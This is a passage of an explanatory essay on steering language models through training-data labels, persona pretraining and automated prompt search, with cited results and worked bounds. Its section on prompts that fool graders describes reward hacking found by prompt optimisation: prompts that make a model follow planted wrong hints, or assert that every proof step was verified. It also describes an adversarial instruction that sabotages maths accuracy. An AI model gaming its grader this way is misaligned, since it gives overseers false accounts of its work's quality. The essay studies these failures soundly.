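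These results support the idea that a model told it is an AI behaves like the AIs described in its training text. They don't test the chess argument, because Tice and colleagues did not check whether asking for better work makes a model imitate a more dangerous AI. Their models were also far too weak to carry out a deception, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world.

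Even so, the experiment suggests a more practical way to condition on trustworthy AI authors. Developers can change what the model learns to expect from an AI instead of describing a safer world in the prompt. Tice and colleagues found that adding the good examples in the last tenth of pre-training provided most of the benefit, so a developer would not need to retrain from scratch. Adding the examples lowered average performance on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

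In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found a stronger case for starting early. They added short first-person reflections to about 10% of the training documents, in the voice of an assistant that follows a set of stated values. Models trained on these reflections throughout pre-training made safer choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, but models trained on them only near the end did not. The advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 19 points in a 3-billion-parameter model, which had also trained on five times as much text. But adding the reflections late was enough to help models resist attempts to extract harmful answers.

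The two studies' results may differ because Tice and colleagues added documents about how AIs behave, while Minder and colleagues added examples of the assistant's own voice. In the second study, the benefits shrank when post-training used answers that did not match that voice. A good AI character in the training data is therefore not enough by itself, because post-training still has to make the assistant play that character.

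## Training with quality labels and control tokens

A model learns what a heading such as "by an expert" means from all the ways people have used those words, so it can attribute the heading to a novelist or an advertiser. Developers who control the training text can avoid much of this ambiguity by labelling every document according to a fixed rule. Researchers call this method conditional pretraining and the labels control tokens.

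### How a label becomes a condition

A program or a judge model scores every document in the training data. The developer turns each score into a label, such as "good" above some threshold and "bad" below it, and places the label before the document. The generative model then learns to predict the next token as usual, with the label as part of the preceding text. After training, a user who wants good text starts the prompt with the "good" label.

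If every document that scores at or above the threshold gets the "good" label, conditioning on that label gives the same distribution as a quantilizer that keeps the top-scoring fraction of the training text. A label given to one document in ten therefore provides at most 3.3 bits of selection, which the judge applies before training starts.

A perfect model trained only on the good documents would have the same distribution as a perfect labelled model asked for good text. Many developers use the first method, called filtering, and discard the weaker text. The two methods can give different results because real models are imperfect and good text is limited. A labelled model trains on everything, so it can learn words, facts and methods from weak documents without imitating them when the user asks for good text. However, a user can also ask it for bad text.

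A control token is still an observation conditional, because it means only that the judge would rate the text highly. Suppose a judge gives its top label to 90% of correct proofs and 30% of flawed ones. The label then triples the odds that a proof is correct, and better training on the same labels cannot increase that factor.

### Good and bad tokens

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared labelling with ordinary training, filtering and three other ways of using scores. Their models were tiny even for 2023, with 124 million parameters and 3.32 billion training tokens. In one experiment, they used a classifier to estimate how likely each sentence in the training data was to be offensive, then put a good or bad token before the sentence based on that estimate. They found that labelling each sentence worked substantially better than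 labelling whole documents.

Across 4,096 texts sampled from each model, the average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 for the labelled model with the good token, about 13 times lower. The same classifier labelled the training data and scored the samples, so the experiment mainly shows that the model learned to produce text that this classifier scores as less toxic. Human readers might not find the text 13 times less offensive.

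The labels worked best when the model had them throughout training. In an experiment on leaking personal information, where a lower score is better, the model scored 0.0013 with labels from the start, 0.0018 with labels only in the second half of training, and 0.0023 with labels only in the last tenth. Korbak's thesis treats both labelled pretraining and reinforcement learning as ways of conditioning a model on evidence about human preferences.

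Filtering produced the code that best followed Python's official style guide, but on two of the three tasks it also reduced the model's general ability the most. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems graded by running the code, ordinary training beat labelling. Only filtering matched ordinary training, and only when each model had 100 attempts per problem. The labels marked whether code followed the style guide, which is weak evidence that it works.

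### Labels for the source

Labels can also give a text's source instead of its quality. The 2019 CTRL model was trained with source labels so that users could ask for text like that from a given source. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) uses source labels to make training more efficient. Its method, MeCo, puts each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of the text for the first 90% of training. The last 10% leaves the domain out so that the model also works without labels.

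A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7 on ten tests after training on 160 billion tokens of labeled documents followed by plain text, compared with 55.7 after ordinary training on the same number of tokens. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so the labels reduced the data needed by a third. When every document had a label until the end of training, with no final stage of plain text, the model's average when tested without a label fell to 50.3.

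Gao and colleagues also replaced each domain with a random string of characters, and the average was again 56.7. The benefit therefore seems to come from marking which documents belong together, and it doesn't depend on what the model knows about Wikipedia or any other site. It also appears when the user supplies no label, so it is an improvement to the model's base distribution and not an effect of conditioning.

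Supplying a label at use raised the average slightly further, from 56.7 to 57.2. For each test, Gao and colleagues wrote a suitable web address, such as the invented factquizmaster.com. The same addresses hardly affected an ordinary model. On common-sense questions without worked examples, accuracy was 54.7% with no address, 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, and 60.9% with that of a trivia site. Gao and colleagues deliberately avoided choosing the addresses by trial and error, so this supports the pointing reading, but an increase from 54.7% to 60.9% is only about 0.15 bits of selection.

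Quality scores can also aid training. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens and tested them with an empty label. The average over nine tests was 46.7 after ordinary training, 46.6 with a three-level quality score before each document, and 47.3 with a score at least ten times finer. With the finer scores, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. Full web addresses did slightly better, at 47.7, and adding quality scores to them gave no further gain by the end of training.

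Fan and colleagues also tried adding five tokens that were the same for every document. These raised the average to 47.1, so part of the benefit may not come from the labels' meaning. Developers now train large models with source labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on documents that began with their content type, language, domain and source.

### When the label is missing

Labels can also make a model worse at inferring what kind of text it is reading. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with artificial languages. The researchers generated strings of symbols from 32 grammars, each defined by five choices between two sets of rules. They labeled half of the training strings with some or all of these choices. They then gave each model the beginning of an unlabeled string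 and checked whether its completion was grammatical.

| Choices revealed in training | 5-symbol prompt | 10-symbol prompt | 25-symbol prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% |

Higuchi and colleagues explain the result with the same kind of sum that describes how a model infers an author. To continue a text, a model has to estimate which grammar produced it and then predict what that grammar would generate next. A label identifies the grammar, so a model trained with labels learns the second step well but gets less practice at the first. After a long prompt the grammar is obvious, and this model does as well as the one trained without labels, or better.

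Average next-token prediction was about equally good in all these models, so a developer watching only that measure would miss the problem. The problem is probably smaller in natural language, since a few words of English usually reveal a lot about their source. But the main tests of MeCo put five worked examples in each prompt, and the grammar study's results suggest that labels do the least harm in that situation.

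### Introspective Training

*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues at NVIDIA and three universities, May 2026) uses quality labels to improve a model's capabilities rather than to make it less offensive. In the method, called Introspective Training, a judge model scores each document on writing style, expertise, educational value, factual content and efficiency. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 5 and writes a critique of one or two sentences. The developer puts either the critique or one of five labels, from "low" to "high", before the document.

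One experiment trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters from scratch on roughly 106 billion tokens. Only two collections of mathematics and code, about 22% of the training text, had labels. The table compares this model with one trained on the same text without labels.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35.8 | 50.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 42.2 | 53.9 |
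| HumanEval (programming) | 32.8 | 37.7 |
| MBPP (programming) | 50.2 | 58.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 40.4 | 42.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder general knowledge) | 19.6 | 24.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 58.1 | 56.1 |
| RACE (reading) | 65.6 | 65.8 |
| Average | 43.1 | 48.7 |

In other experiments, which started from a partly trained model, training with labels reached the same scores with up to 2.8 times less computing. That figure includes the judge's computing. This can be modest because the judge processes each document only once, however many times the model trains on it, and because judging takes about a third as much computing as training for the same number of parameters and tokens.

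The improvement depended on supplying a label at use. After the partly trained model had continued training on the same mixture, it averaged 46.8 without a label, the same as the ordinary model. It averaged 53.1 with "medium-high" and 46.6 with "low". This is an effect of conditioning, unlike the benefit of MeCo. The need for a label may also explain why Fan and colleagues, who tested with an empty label, saw no benefit from their three-level scores. Their documents had also already passed a quality filter, which left less for a label to distinguish.

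Gains were smaller in fine-tuning, where labels raised the average by 0.8 to 1.7 points on three sets of worked examples. Cui and colleagues suggest that people had already curated these examples, so their quality varied less. On one set, they also had the judge compare examples in pairs and check whether the answers were correct, which increased the gain from 1.7 to 2.4 points.

Labels had mixed results for a model with 12 billion parameters that had already trained on 18 trillion tokens. When training continued on code, labels raised the HumanEval score by 10.3 points over ordinary training, to 70.0, but lowered the MBPP score by 4.7, to 55.3. On mathematics, further training lowered the GSM8K score from 92.1 to 78.3 without labels and to 87.5 with them.

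### How the researchers chose the label at use

Cui and colleagues tried the available labels on the benchmarks and reported the best results, rather than using only "high", the natural choice for someone who wants the best possible output. The table shows the results for each label after the partly trained model continued training on mathematics (first two columns) or code (other two).

| Label at use | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
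|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 49.4 | 48.5 | 36.0 | 50.3 |
| Medium-high | 49.1 | 49.0 | 43.2 | 56.6 |
| Medium | 52.1 | 45.1 | 42.0 | 59.6 |
| Medium-low | 48.5 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 60.6 |
| Low | 28.7 | 34.4 | 38.5 | 58.5 |
| None | 48.2 | 35.2 | 37.5 | 40.1 |
| Ordinary training | 43.9 | 38.9 | 35.6 | 49.6 |

The paper highlights gains of 10.1 points on MATH, using the label "medium-high", and 9.2 points on HumanEval, using "medium-low". A user who had chosen "high" in advance would have gained 9.6 points on MATH but only 0.4 on HumanEval.

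The choice of label mattered less for the model trained on the broad mixture, where the same label was used for all eight benchmarks. That model averaged 51.7 with "high", a gain of 4.9 points, compared with a gain of 6.3 points with "medium-high".

Written critiques offered more options than labels. Cui and colleagues had the AI model Claude search the judge's critiques and write 27 typical ones for mathematics and 23 for code, some favorable and some not. For the broad mixture, they tested all 50 on the benchmarks and used the best. The model trained on critiques averaged 55.7, higher than with any label. But the ordinary model, which had not been trained on critiques, also improved from 46.8 to 49.6 when given the best of the 50.

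The comparison between the two models is reasonably fair, because Cui and colleagues gave the ordinary model the same choice of prefixes. But both scores are probably too high, because they chose the prefix using the same benchmarks that they used to measure the result. If all 50 prefixes were equally good and chance typically moved each score by one point, the best would still score about 2.2 points above the average. Choosing the prefix on a separate set of problems would have avoided this. The search was small, since picking one prefix from 50 is at most 5.6 bits of selection, far less than the 39.9 bits needed to select the unwritten proof.

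### Why "high" gave worse code

The judge used criteria for educational writing. One critique for the lowest score faults a text for being a code snippet rather than a written document, and one for the second-highest score praises the code but faults it for teaching nothing. So a "low" label on a program could easily mean that it was short and had no explanations.

Only about 3.5% of the code collection received the top score. Cui and colleagues describe this code as more templated and narrower in style, and suggest that the judge mistook conventional code for good code. On MBPP, programs written under "high" averaged 1,474 characters, compared with 915 under "medium-low", and were nearly three times as likely to fail because they tried to load an unavailable software library. The model seems to have learned the judge's standard for "high", which was a poor guide to whether code works.

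The "high" label also led the model trained on the broad mixture to misname functions. MBPP prompts include a test that calls the required function by name, such as find_Volume, so a program that uses a more descriptive name, such as calculate_triangular_prism_volume, fails the test. The model used the wrong name in 58.3% of its programs under "high", compared with 3.9% without a label, and its score fell from 49.6 without a label to 21.8 under "high".

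Cui and colleagues consider this a flaw in the test. They changed the prompt to include the first line of the function, so the model could not rename it, and used this version for their other MBPP results. The change is reasonable for measuring programming skill, but a user who needs a function with a particular name would count the original answers as failures. In the earlier experiment with assistants, expert personas similarly made models less likely to follow explicit instructions.

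With the revised test, the model scored 52.1 without a label, 59.4 with "high" and 61.5 with "low". On this benchmark, having a label apparently mattered more than which label it was. Only the two collections of mathematics and code in the broad mixture had labels, so any label also indicated that a document came from one of them. Some of the gain may therefore come from identifying the source. That can't explain the results in mathematics, where "low" reduced the GSM8K score from 30.9 to 21.2 and "high" raised it to 43.9.

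### Labelling or filtering

Cui and colleagues also tested whether discarding the weaker documents would be enough. They trained models on mathematics from only the top level, the top two or the top three, always with labels. Including lower levels gave better results, and the gap widened with more training. The model trained on only the top level eventually got worse, probably because its training kept repeating the same documents.

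Filtering looks better when good text is plentiful. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) trained models without repeating any document. Accuracy on a school science test generally rose as they kept a smaller, higher-scoring share of a very large collection of web text. Filtering also saves the computation that a model trained with labels spends on weak documents. So labelling has its clearest advantage when the best text would run out before the end of training.

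Much of the text developers use has already been filtered. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that one widely used collection, DCLM-Baseline, keeps only 2.1% of the original web text after removing duplicates and low-quality pages. That amounts to 5.6 bits of selection, though part of it comes from removing duplicates, which is not selection for quality. The paper also finds that pre-training is "surprisingly resilient" to the kinds of text these filters remove, which weakens the case for discarding it.

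Labelling is the wrong way to keep an ability out of a model, because the model still learns from the labelled text, and a label such as "dangerous" would give users a convenient way to ask for what it learned. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed medical text from the training data, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For their largest models, reaching a given level of medical ability then took about 7,000 times as much compute.

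### What a label can add

The top label can only mark the documents that the judge rates best in the training data. Cui and colleagues print a lesson on how to test statistically whether dogs are heavier than cats, which received full marks on every criterion, including expertise. A model that imitates such documents may solve more school problems, but the documents are far less advanced than a proof of an open conjecture, and the scale has no level above 5 for work of that quality.

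Suppose the top label covers 3.5% of the mathematics in the training data, as it did for code. If the label works perfectly, asking for it makes any text at most about 29 times as likely. A proof with a one-in-a-trillion chance would then have at best a one-in-35-billion chance. The same limit applies to hidden harms, so asking for the top label is a mild form of selection with a correspondingly good guarantee on how much more likely it can make them.

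In a written critique, the mathematician could describe a document as the first correct proof of the conjecture, although no critique in the training data says anything like that. The model would then have to extrapolate beyond the critiques it was trained on, as when someone asks a game-playing agent for a score that no player has reached. The judge would also have trouble telling such a proof from a polished argument with a hidden gap, so training is unlikely to have taught the model the difference.

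Other ways of scoring documents are also biased. Nait Saada and colleagues studied a common filter, a classifier trained to tell a small set of trusted documents from ordinary web pages. It gives high scores to text that is much more common in the trusted set than on the web. Filtering by this score improved results on the science test but often made models worse at predicting the trusted documents themselves. The researchers conclude that the classifier helps mainly by removing bad text, and that it gives higher scores to documents resembling the benchmarks.

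Developers also have to choose their labels before training, so anyone who later wants to control a different property has to train a new model. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this "pre-committing" in *Steerable by Design*. Their model, Mancelle-3B, has 844 labels, each for a group of related features they found in another model's internal activity. The labels change from one short segment of text to the next and reach the model through a separate channel that the text cannot alter. Users could steer Mancelle-3B more strongly than comparable models, and it better resisted prompts designed to undo the steering.

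When a byline is used to request expert writing, an early mistake in the text can cancel the request. A channel of this kind could prevent that. But Castillo and colleagues kept only features that appear in at least one in 100,000 segments of training text, so they could not have included one as rare as "contains the first proof of this conjecture".

For mathematics, a developer could replace the judge with a proof-checking program and label every formal proof in the training data as correct or incorrect. Even a proof with a convincing error would then be labeled incorrect. The model could learn from many thousands of proofs what correct ones have in common. This might well improve its attempts at the conjecture, but it would still have to find the proof itself.

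## Searching for the condition that works

Cui and colleagues ran a small search, choosing one prefix from 50. Other researchers have automated the search, using language models to write candidate prompts and testing them in large numbers. Their experiments directly test the search reading because they show how many prompts and outputs it took to find a good condition.

### Propose, score, keep and revise

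Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, introduced an early search method, Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE). It shows a language model a few worked examples of a task, such as words paired with their second letters, and the model proposes instructions that could have produced those examples. APE gives each instruction to the target model along with some questions and counts the correct answers. It drops the weakest instructions, tests the others on more questions, and returns the one with the highest score.

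APE's instructions did at least as well as human-written ones on all 24 simple language tasks. Leaving out the highest and lowest scores, the average was 0.810 for APE's instructions and 0.749 for the human-written ones. APE also beat an earlier method that used a model's instructions without searching among them. Zhou and colleagues tried having the language model write variations on the best instructions, but the top instruction tended to stay the same, so they left this step out by default.

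The proposals also involve conditioning. Zhou and colleagues describe them as approximate samples from the distribution of instructions conditioned on a high score. A language model that has learned what good instructions look like can therefore avoid much of the trial and error.

OPRO, a method from 2023, relies more on revision, showing the proposing model earlier prompts with their scores. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) goes further. It runs a prompt on a small batch of training tasks and records the model's reasoning, its outputs, their scores and any error messages. A language model uses this record to identify what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same batch, GEPA tests it on a separate validation set and adds it to a pool of prompts.

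GEPA then picks another prompt to revise from those in the pool that hold the best score on at least one validation task, favoring prompts that lead on many. This keeps the search from using its whole budget on one early success. On four benchmarks, always revising the best prompt gained 6.05 points on average, while GEPA's rule gained 12.44.

The table compares GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights. Both started from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and were tested on questions that neither had used. GRPO had 24,000 attempts per benchmark, where an attempt is one scored run of the system.

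| Benchmark | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts from documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
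| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA used most of its attempts for validation, which only helps choose among prompts. It learned how to revise the prompts from between 79 and 737 attempts. Newer methods, including *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) and *AdaGEPA* (2026), try to use the budget better. AdaGEPA adapts how it allocates feedback.

### How much search the gains took

In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) tested how much of the improvement depends on revision. Chen's simpler method shows a language model a few random training examples, asks it to write a prompt, scores the prompt on validation questions and keeps it if it beats the best so far. With GPT-4.1 mini, this raised the average score over the same six benchmarks from 50.2 to 61.1. Chen's own run of GEPA reached the same average but used more than twice as many attempts. GEPA scored higher on HotpotQA and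 LiveBench-Math but lower on HoVer, PUPA and IFBench.

The simpler method made 1,020 attempts on HotpotQA, which works out to only 20 prompts. Picking one of them, which is 4.3 bits of selection, raised accuracy from 36.1% to 59.0%. If every question had the same 36.1% chance of a correct answer without the new prompt, sampling two answers per question and keeping a correct one if there was one would also give about 59%. But that would require an extra sample for every question and a checker that recognizes correct answers. The prompt search needs a checker only while it runs, and after about 1,020 questions it has saved as many samples as it used.

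Searching longer did not always help. With six times the budget, accuracy on HotpotQA rose to 63.7% for GPT-4.1 mini but fell from 61.3% to 60.3% for Qwen3-8B. On LiveBench-Math, tripling the budget raised the validation score but lowered the score on new questions.

Validation scores can greatly overstate how well a prompt works. On IFBench, the chosen prompt scored 96.7% in validation but 51.5% on new questions, where the original prompt scored 48.1%. Chen attributes such gaps to the winner's curse, in which the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. But luck can't explain the whole 45-point gap. If Chen tested 20 equally good prompts on 30 questions, which fits the reported budget, luck would typically raise the best score by no more than about 17 points. The validation questions were probably also easier.

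Even a gain on new questions may have little to do with ability. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on competition mathematics from 85.2% to 90.8%. A hand-written prompt raised it by 2 points, which could be chance. Part of GEPA's gain came from telling the model how to format its answers, for example as exact values instead of decimals, so that answers that had nearly matched the reference answers now matched them.

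The mathematician can't run this kind of search on the conjecture itself, because every prompt would almost certainly score zero. The mathematician would have to search on problems the model sometimes solves and hope that the best prompt for those also helps with the conjecture.

### How much a prompt can carry

If a model's vocabulary has V tokens, there are V^k possible prompts of k tokens, so a prompt can carry up to k × log₂ V bits. With a vocabulary of 100,000, that is about 16.6 bits per token. Chen's HotpotQA prompt had 591 tokens and could carry at most about 9,800 bits, while GEPA's had 2,105 tokens and could carry at most about 35,000. A quantilizer that keeps the top 1% of outputs supplies only 6.6 bits of selection. Three tokens can carry more than the 39.9 bits needed to single out the unwritten proof. A long enough prompt could contain the whole proof, and the model would only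 have to copy it.

No search comes close to using all this capacity. Suppose a language model writes m prompts independently, and let R(x) be the probability of output x when the prompt is one of these proposals taken at random. Someone picks the best prompt by any rule and draws a fresh output from it. As with best-of-n sampling, the choice can make any output at most m times as likely, so

P(x) ≤ m × R(x).

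Choosing the best of 1,000 prompts therefore adds at most 10 bits.

However, those 10 bits are relative to the average proposal, not the bare conjecture. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 includes the key lemma and makes a correct proof likely. Searching through 1,000 prompts can then turn a one-in-a-trillion output into a typical one, a shift of about 40 bits. The other 30 bits come from the model that proposed the lemma, so counting only the number of prompts leaves them out.

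The bound also fails once the search revises its prompts. GEPA bases later prompts on earlier scores and written feedback, which can carry far more information than a choice among finished prompts. In the extreme case, the feedback could contain the correct answers and the next prompt could list them.

A short prompt can also have a large effect. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find an instruction that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics without contradicting the task. The instruction it found added a few facts, such as that honey never spoils and dolphins sleep with one eye open. The model's accuracy fell from 76% to 10% on problems from a later year than those used in the search. It mostly ended its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of an answer. Limiting a prompt's length therefore doesn't usefully limit how much the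 prompt can change the model's behavior, as Wahi (2026) argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*.

### A prompt that fools the grader

Suppose the mathematician tries three prompts on practice problems and has another model judge the proofs. The judge accepts every correct proof and usually only 10% of flawed ones, but it accepts 60% of flawed proofs that include a claim that someone has verified every step.

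| Added to the problem | Correct | Flawed but accepted | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 7% | 37% |
| "Check each step before continuing" | 40% | 6% | 46% |
| "State that every step has been verified" | 25% | 45% | 70% |

A search for the highest score picks the third prompt, which produces the fewest correct proofs. With this prompt, 64% of the accepted proofs are flawed, compared with 13% with the second prompt. If the mathematician uses the third prompt on the open conjecture, where almost every attempt is flawed, the judge will accept about 60% of the attempts, and almost none of the accepted proofs will be correct.

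Adding a quantilizer does not solve the problem. If it keeps the half of the outputs that the judge rates highest, flawed but accepted proofs can become at most twice as common as before. That limits them to 14% for the bare problem and 90% for the third prompt, where the actual figure would be 64%. The guarantee holds in both cases, but it is relative to the distribution that the prompt produces, and the search chose a prompt for which flawed but accepted proofs were already common.

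A quantilizer's guarantee is useful only if there is some reason to trust the distribution it starts from, such as long experience with human writers. A search for high scores undermines that trust, because a prompt can get a high score either by improving the work or by exploiting the grader. If the proposals are independent, some protection remains. For a hidden cost that is never negative, choosing among m prompts and then keeping the best fraction q of the outputs gives

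expected cost ≤ (m/q) × expected cost under a random proposal.

With 1,000 prompts and the top 1% of outputs, the multiplier is 100,000. Even this limit doesn't apply if the search revises its prompts.

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, ran GEPA with deliberately faulty graders. In one experiment, half of the multiple-choice questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the grader rewarded that answer. GEPA found a 664-character prompt that told the model to choose any option marked with a black square and otherwise answer normally. The faulty grader scored the results at 0.89, but the true score was 0.39, because the model followed the hint every time, getting all the hinted questions wrong, and also missed some of the others.

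Another experiment resembles the mathematician's problem more closely. The model had to link two words through a chain of common phrases and then list reasons each link might be invalid. The grader read these reasons and could be swayed by them. The best prompt told the model to state that every link was valid and never to express doubt. It scored 0.63 with the faulty grader and 0.24 on the true measure.

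In most of these runs, Biddulph and Carroll explicitly asked the proposing model to look for ways to exploit the grader, because it seemed unlikely to suggest them otherwise. The experiments therefore show that a prompt search can find such exploits, but not how often an ordinary search does. However, Wahi describes a case from a system in commercial use, where a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge model approved from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge tended to approve. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

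Limiting the search to a narrow range of conditions can raise or lower true quality, depending on which outputs are scored too high. Wahi calculates an example with five possible outputs, whose average true quality is 0.31 before any optimization. When the score was too high for two rare, poor outputs, searching a narrow range raised true quality to 0.60, while best-of-n sampling with thousands of samples lowered it to about 0.10. When the score was too high for the most common output, searching the same range lowered true quality to 0.04.

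Searching for prompts has the advantage that people can read the result. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model delete the instructions that exploited the grader, which lowered the faulty score and raised the true one. When they used reinforcement learning instead, the trained models often exploited the grader without mentioning it in their reasoning. But people can't always tell what a prompt will do by reading it, and few would guess that a remark about honey could make a model much worse at mathematics.

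### Conditions chosen in advance

These problems apply much less to a plain condition chosen in advance for a stated reason. The mathematician might write the journal heading because real pages that open this way usually contain correct proofs. Even choosing the best of eight such headings would add at most three bits. The heading could still fail because the model explains it away, but not because someone tuned it to the judge's mistakes.

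Plain prompts can also be hard to improve. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA revised a hand-written prompt for a model that reviews another model's use of software tools. The new prompt was about 4.5 times as long and raised accuracy by 1.5 points on one measure and 2.8 on another.

A better prompt found by search may work for many tasks. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write programs for an AMD chip, and the programs used an average of 4.25% of the chip's capacity for a certain kind of calculation. When GEPA searched for good programs across the whole set of tasks, the best it found for each task averaged 30.52%. A single prompt from that search, used for every task, averaged 26.85%, achieving 86% of the improvement. This suggests that the prompt didn't just happen to suit one task, although the researchers measured it on the same tasks GEPA had searched on.

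The pointing reading does not fit this case well either. GEPA's feedback could include passages from technical manuals, chosen according to the errors in earlier programs, so the resulting prompt probably gave the model new facts about the chip. A prompt for the unwritten proof could likewise supply a lemma that the model has never seen, but someone would have to find the lemma first.

Evidence is mixed on whether prompts optimized for one model work for others. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts optimized for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimized for GPT-4.1 mini itself. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found that the advantage of GEPA's prompts did not reliably carry over to other models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, hand-written prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning did better than GEPA's on both of the paper's benchmarks. A prompt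 that depends on one model's quirks is more like a seed than a prompt that works for many models is.

### Fine-tuning as an implicit condition

Hubinger and colleagues count some fine-tuning as conditioning, and in a weak sense all fine-tuning is. Let P be the original model's distribution and Q the fine-tuned model's, and suppose that training made no output more than K times as likely. Let c be a condition that holds for each output x with probability Q(x) / (K × P(x)). Summing over outputs gives P(c) = 1/K, and Bayes' rule then gives P(x | c) = Q(x), so conditioning the original model on c produces exactly the fine-tuned model's distribution.

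But c may not mean anything that a person could put into words, so we learn little from this about what training did. A stronger claim is that some ordinary prompt would make the original model behave like the fine-tuned one. With KL-penalized training, for example, c roughly means that the output earned a high reward, but writing "this output earned a high reward" in a prompt might not have the same effect.

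Biddulph and Carroll tested something close to the stronger claim. They trained a model with reinforcement learning, showed its answers and scores to the model that proposes prompts in GEPA, and asked for a prompt that would make the original model behave the same way. These examples significantly improved the prompts in at least one of three settings, so a prompt could express part of what the model had learned. But in two of the three settings, no prompt fully matched reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also used 20 to 160 times as many attempts as GEPA, and they tested only one model.

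The comparison with GRPO mostly favors prompts. On HotpotQA, a prompt gained 20 points and GRPO only one, so GRPO missed behavior that the original model could produce when instructed. Wahi warns against confusing what a method can express with what its search happens to find, and this applies to prompts too. On AIME-2025, GRPO gained 10.7 points and GEPA 4.7. That could mean better mathematical reasoning is hard to put into an instruction, but the benchmark has only 30 problems, so the gap is less than two problems. On LiveBench-Math, the two methods were about equal.

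Fine-tuning also makes it harder to tell how much search went into a good answer, because the trained model needs no special prompt. If each of GRPO's 24,000 attempts received only a pass or a fail, the scores could provide up to 24,000 bits of information, compared with 4.3 bits from choosing one of Chen's 20 HotpotQA prompts. When an assistant proves a conjecture given only the statement, the company that trained it may have done a great deal of searching even though the mathematician did none.

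## Whether excellent outputs were already within the model's reach

Training can give a model a new ability or make an existing one easier to use. One way to tell which happened is to count how many attempts the base model, which has only been pre-trained, needs to produce an excellent output. If it writes a correct proof once in 100 attempts, the right condition might make correct proofs typical. If it would not write one in any practical number of attempts, conditioning has very little existing ability to draw on.

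### Pass@k

Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model's pass@k score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. One correct answer among hundreds of wrong ones earns full credit on a problem, even if nobody could identify it, so pass@k measures what a model can produce rather than how useful the model is.

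Suppose a benchmark has two problems. A base model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average score on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. If a problem counts as solved when any of 14 attempts succeeds, however, the base model is slightly ahead, at 51% to 50%, and with 256 attempts it leads by 99.7% to 50%. The trained model can't get past 50% because it never solves the second problem, though it is still much better for someone who wants one answer.

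A model that scores zero on a problem may still be able to solve it. A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has about a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. If the unwritten proof has a one-in-a-trillion chance of appearing in each attempt, its chance of appearing at least once in 1,024 attempts (pass@1,024) is about one in a billion, so no practical test of this kind could distinguish it from a proof the model can never write.

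### Base models with many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program rewards a model for a correct final answer or for code that passes its tests. For mathematics, they mainly compared Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen2.5 models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) before and after this training, on six benchmarks ranging from school problems to the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). They also tested models on programming and on mathematics with images, using values of k such as 128 and 1,024.

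The trained models were better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the base models could solve nearly every problem that their trained versions could.

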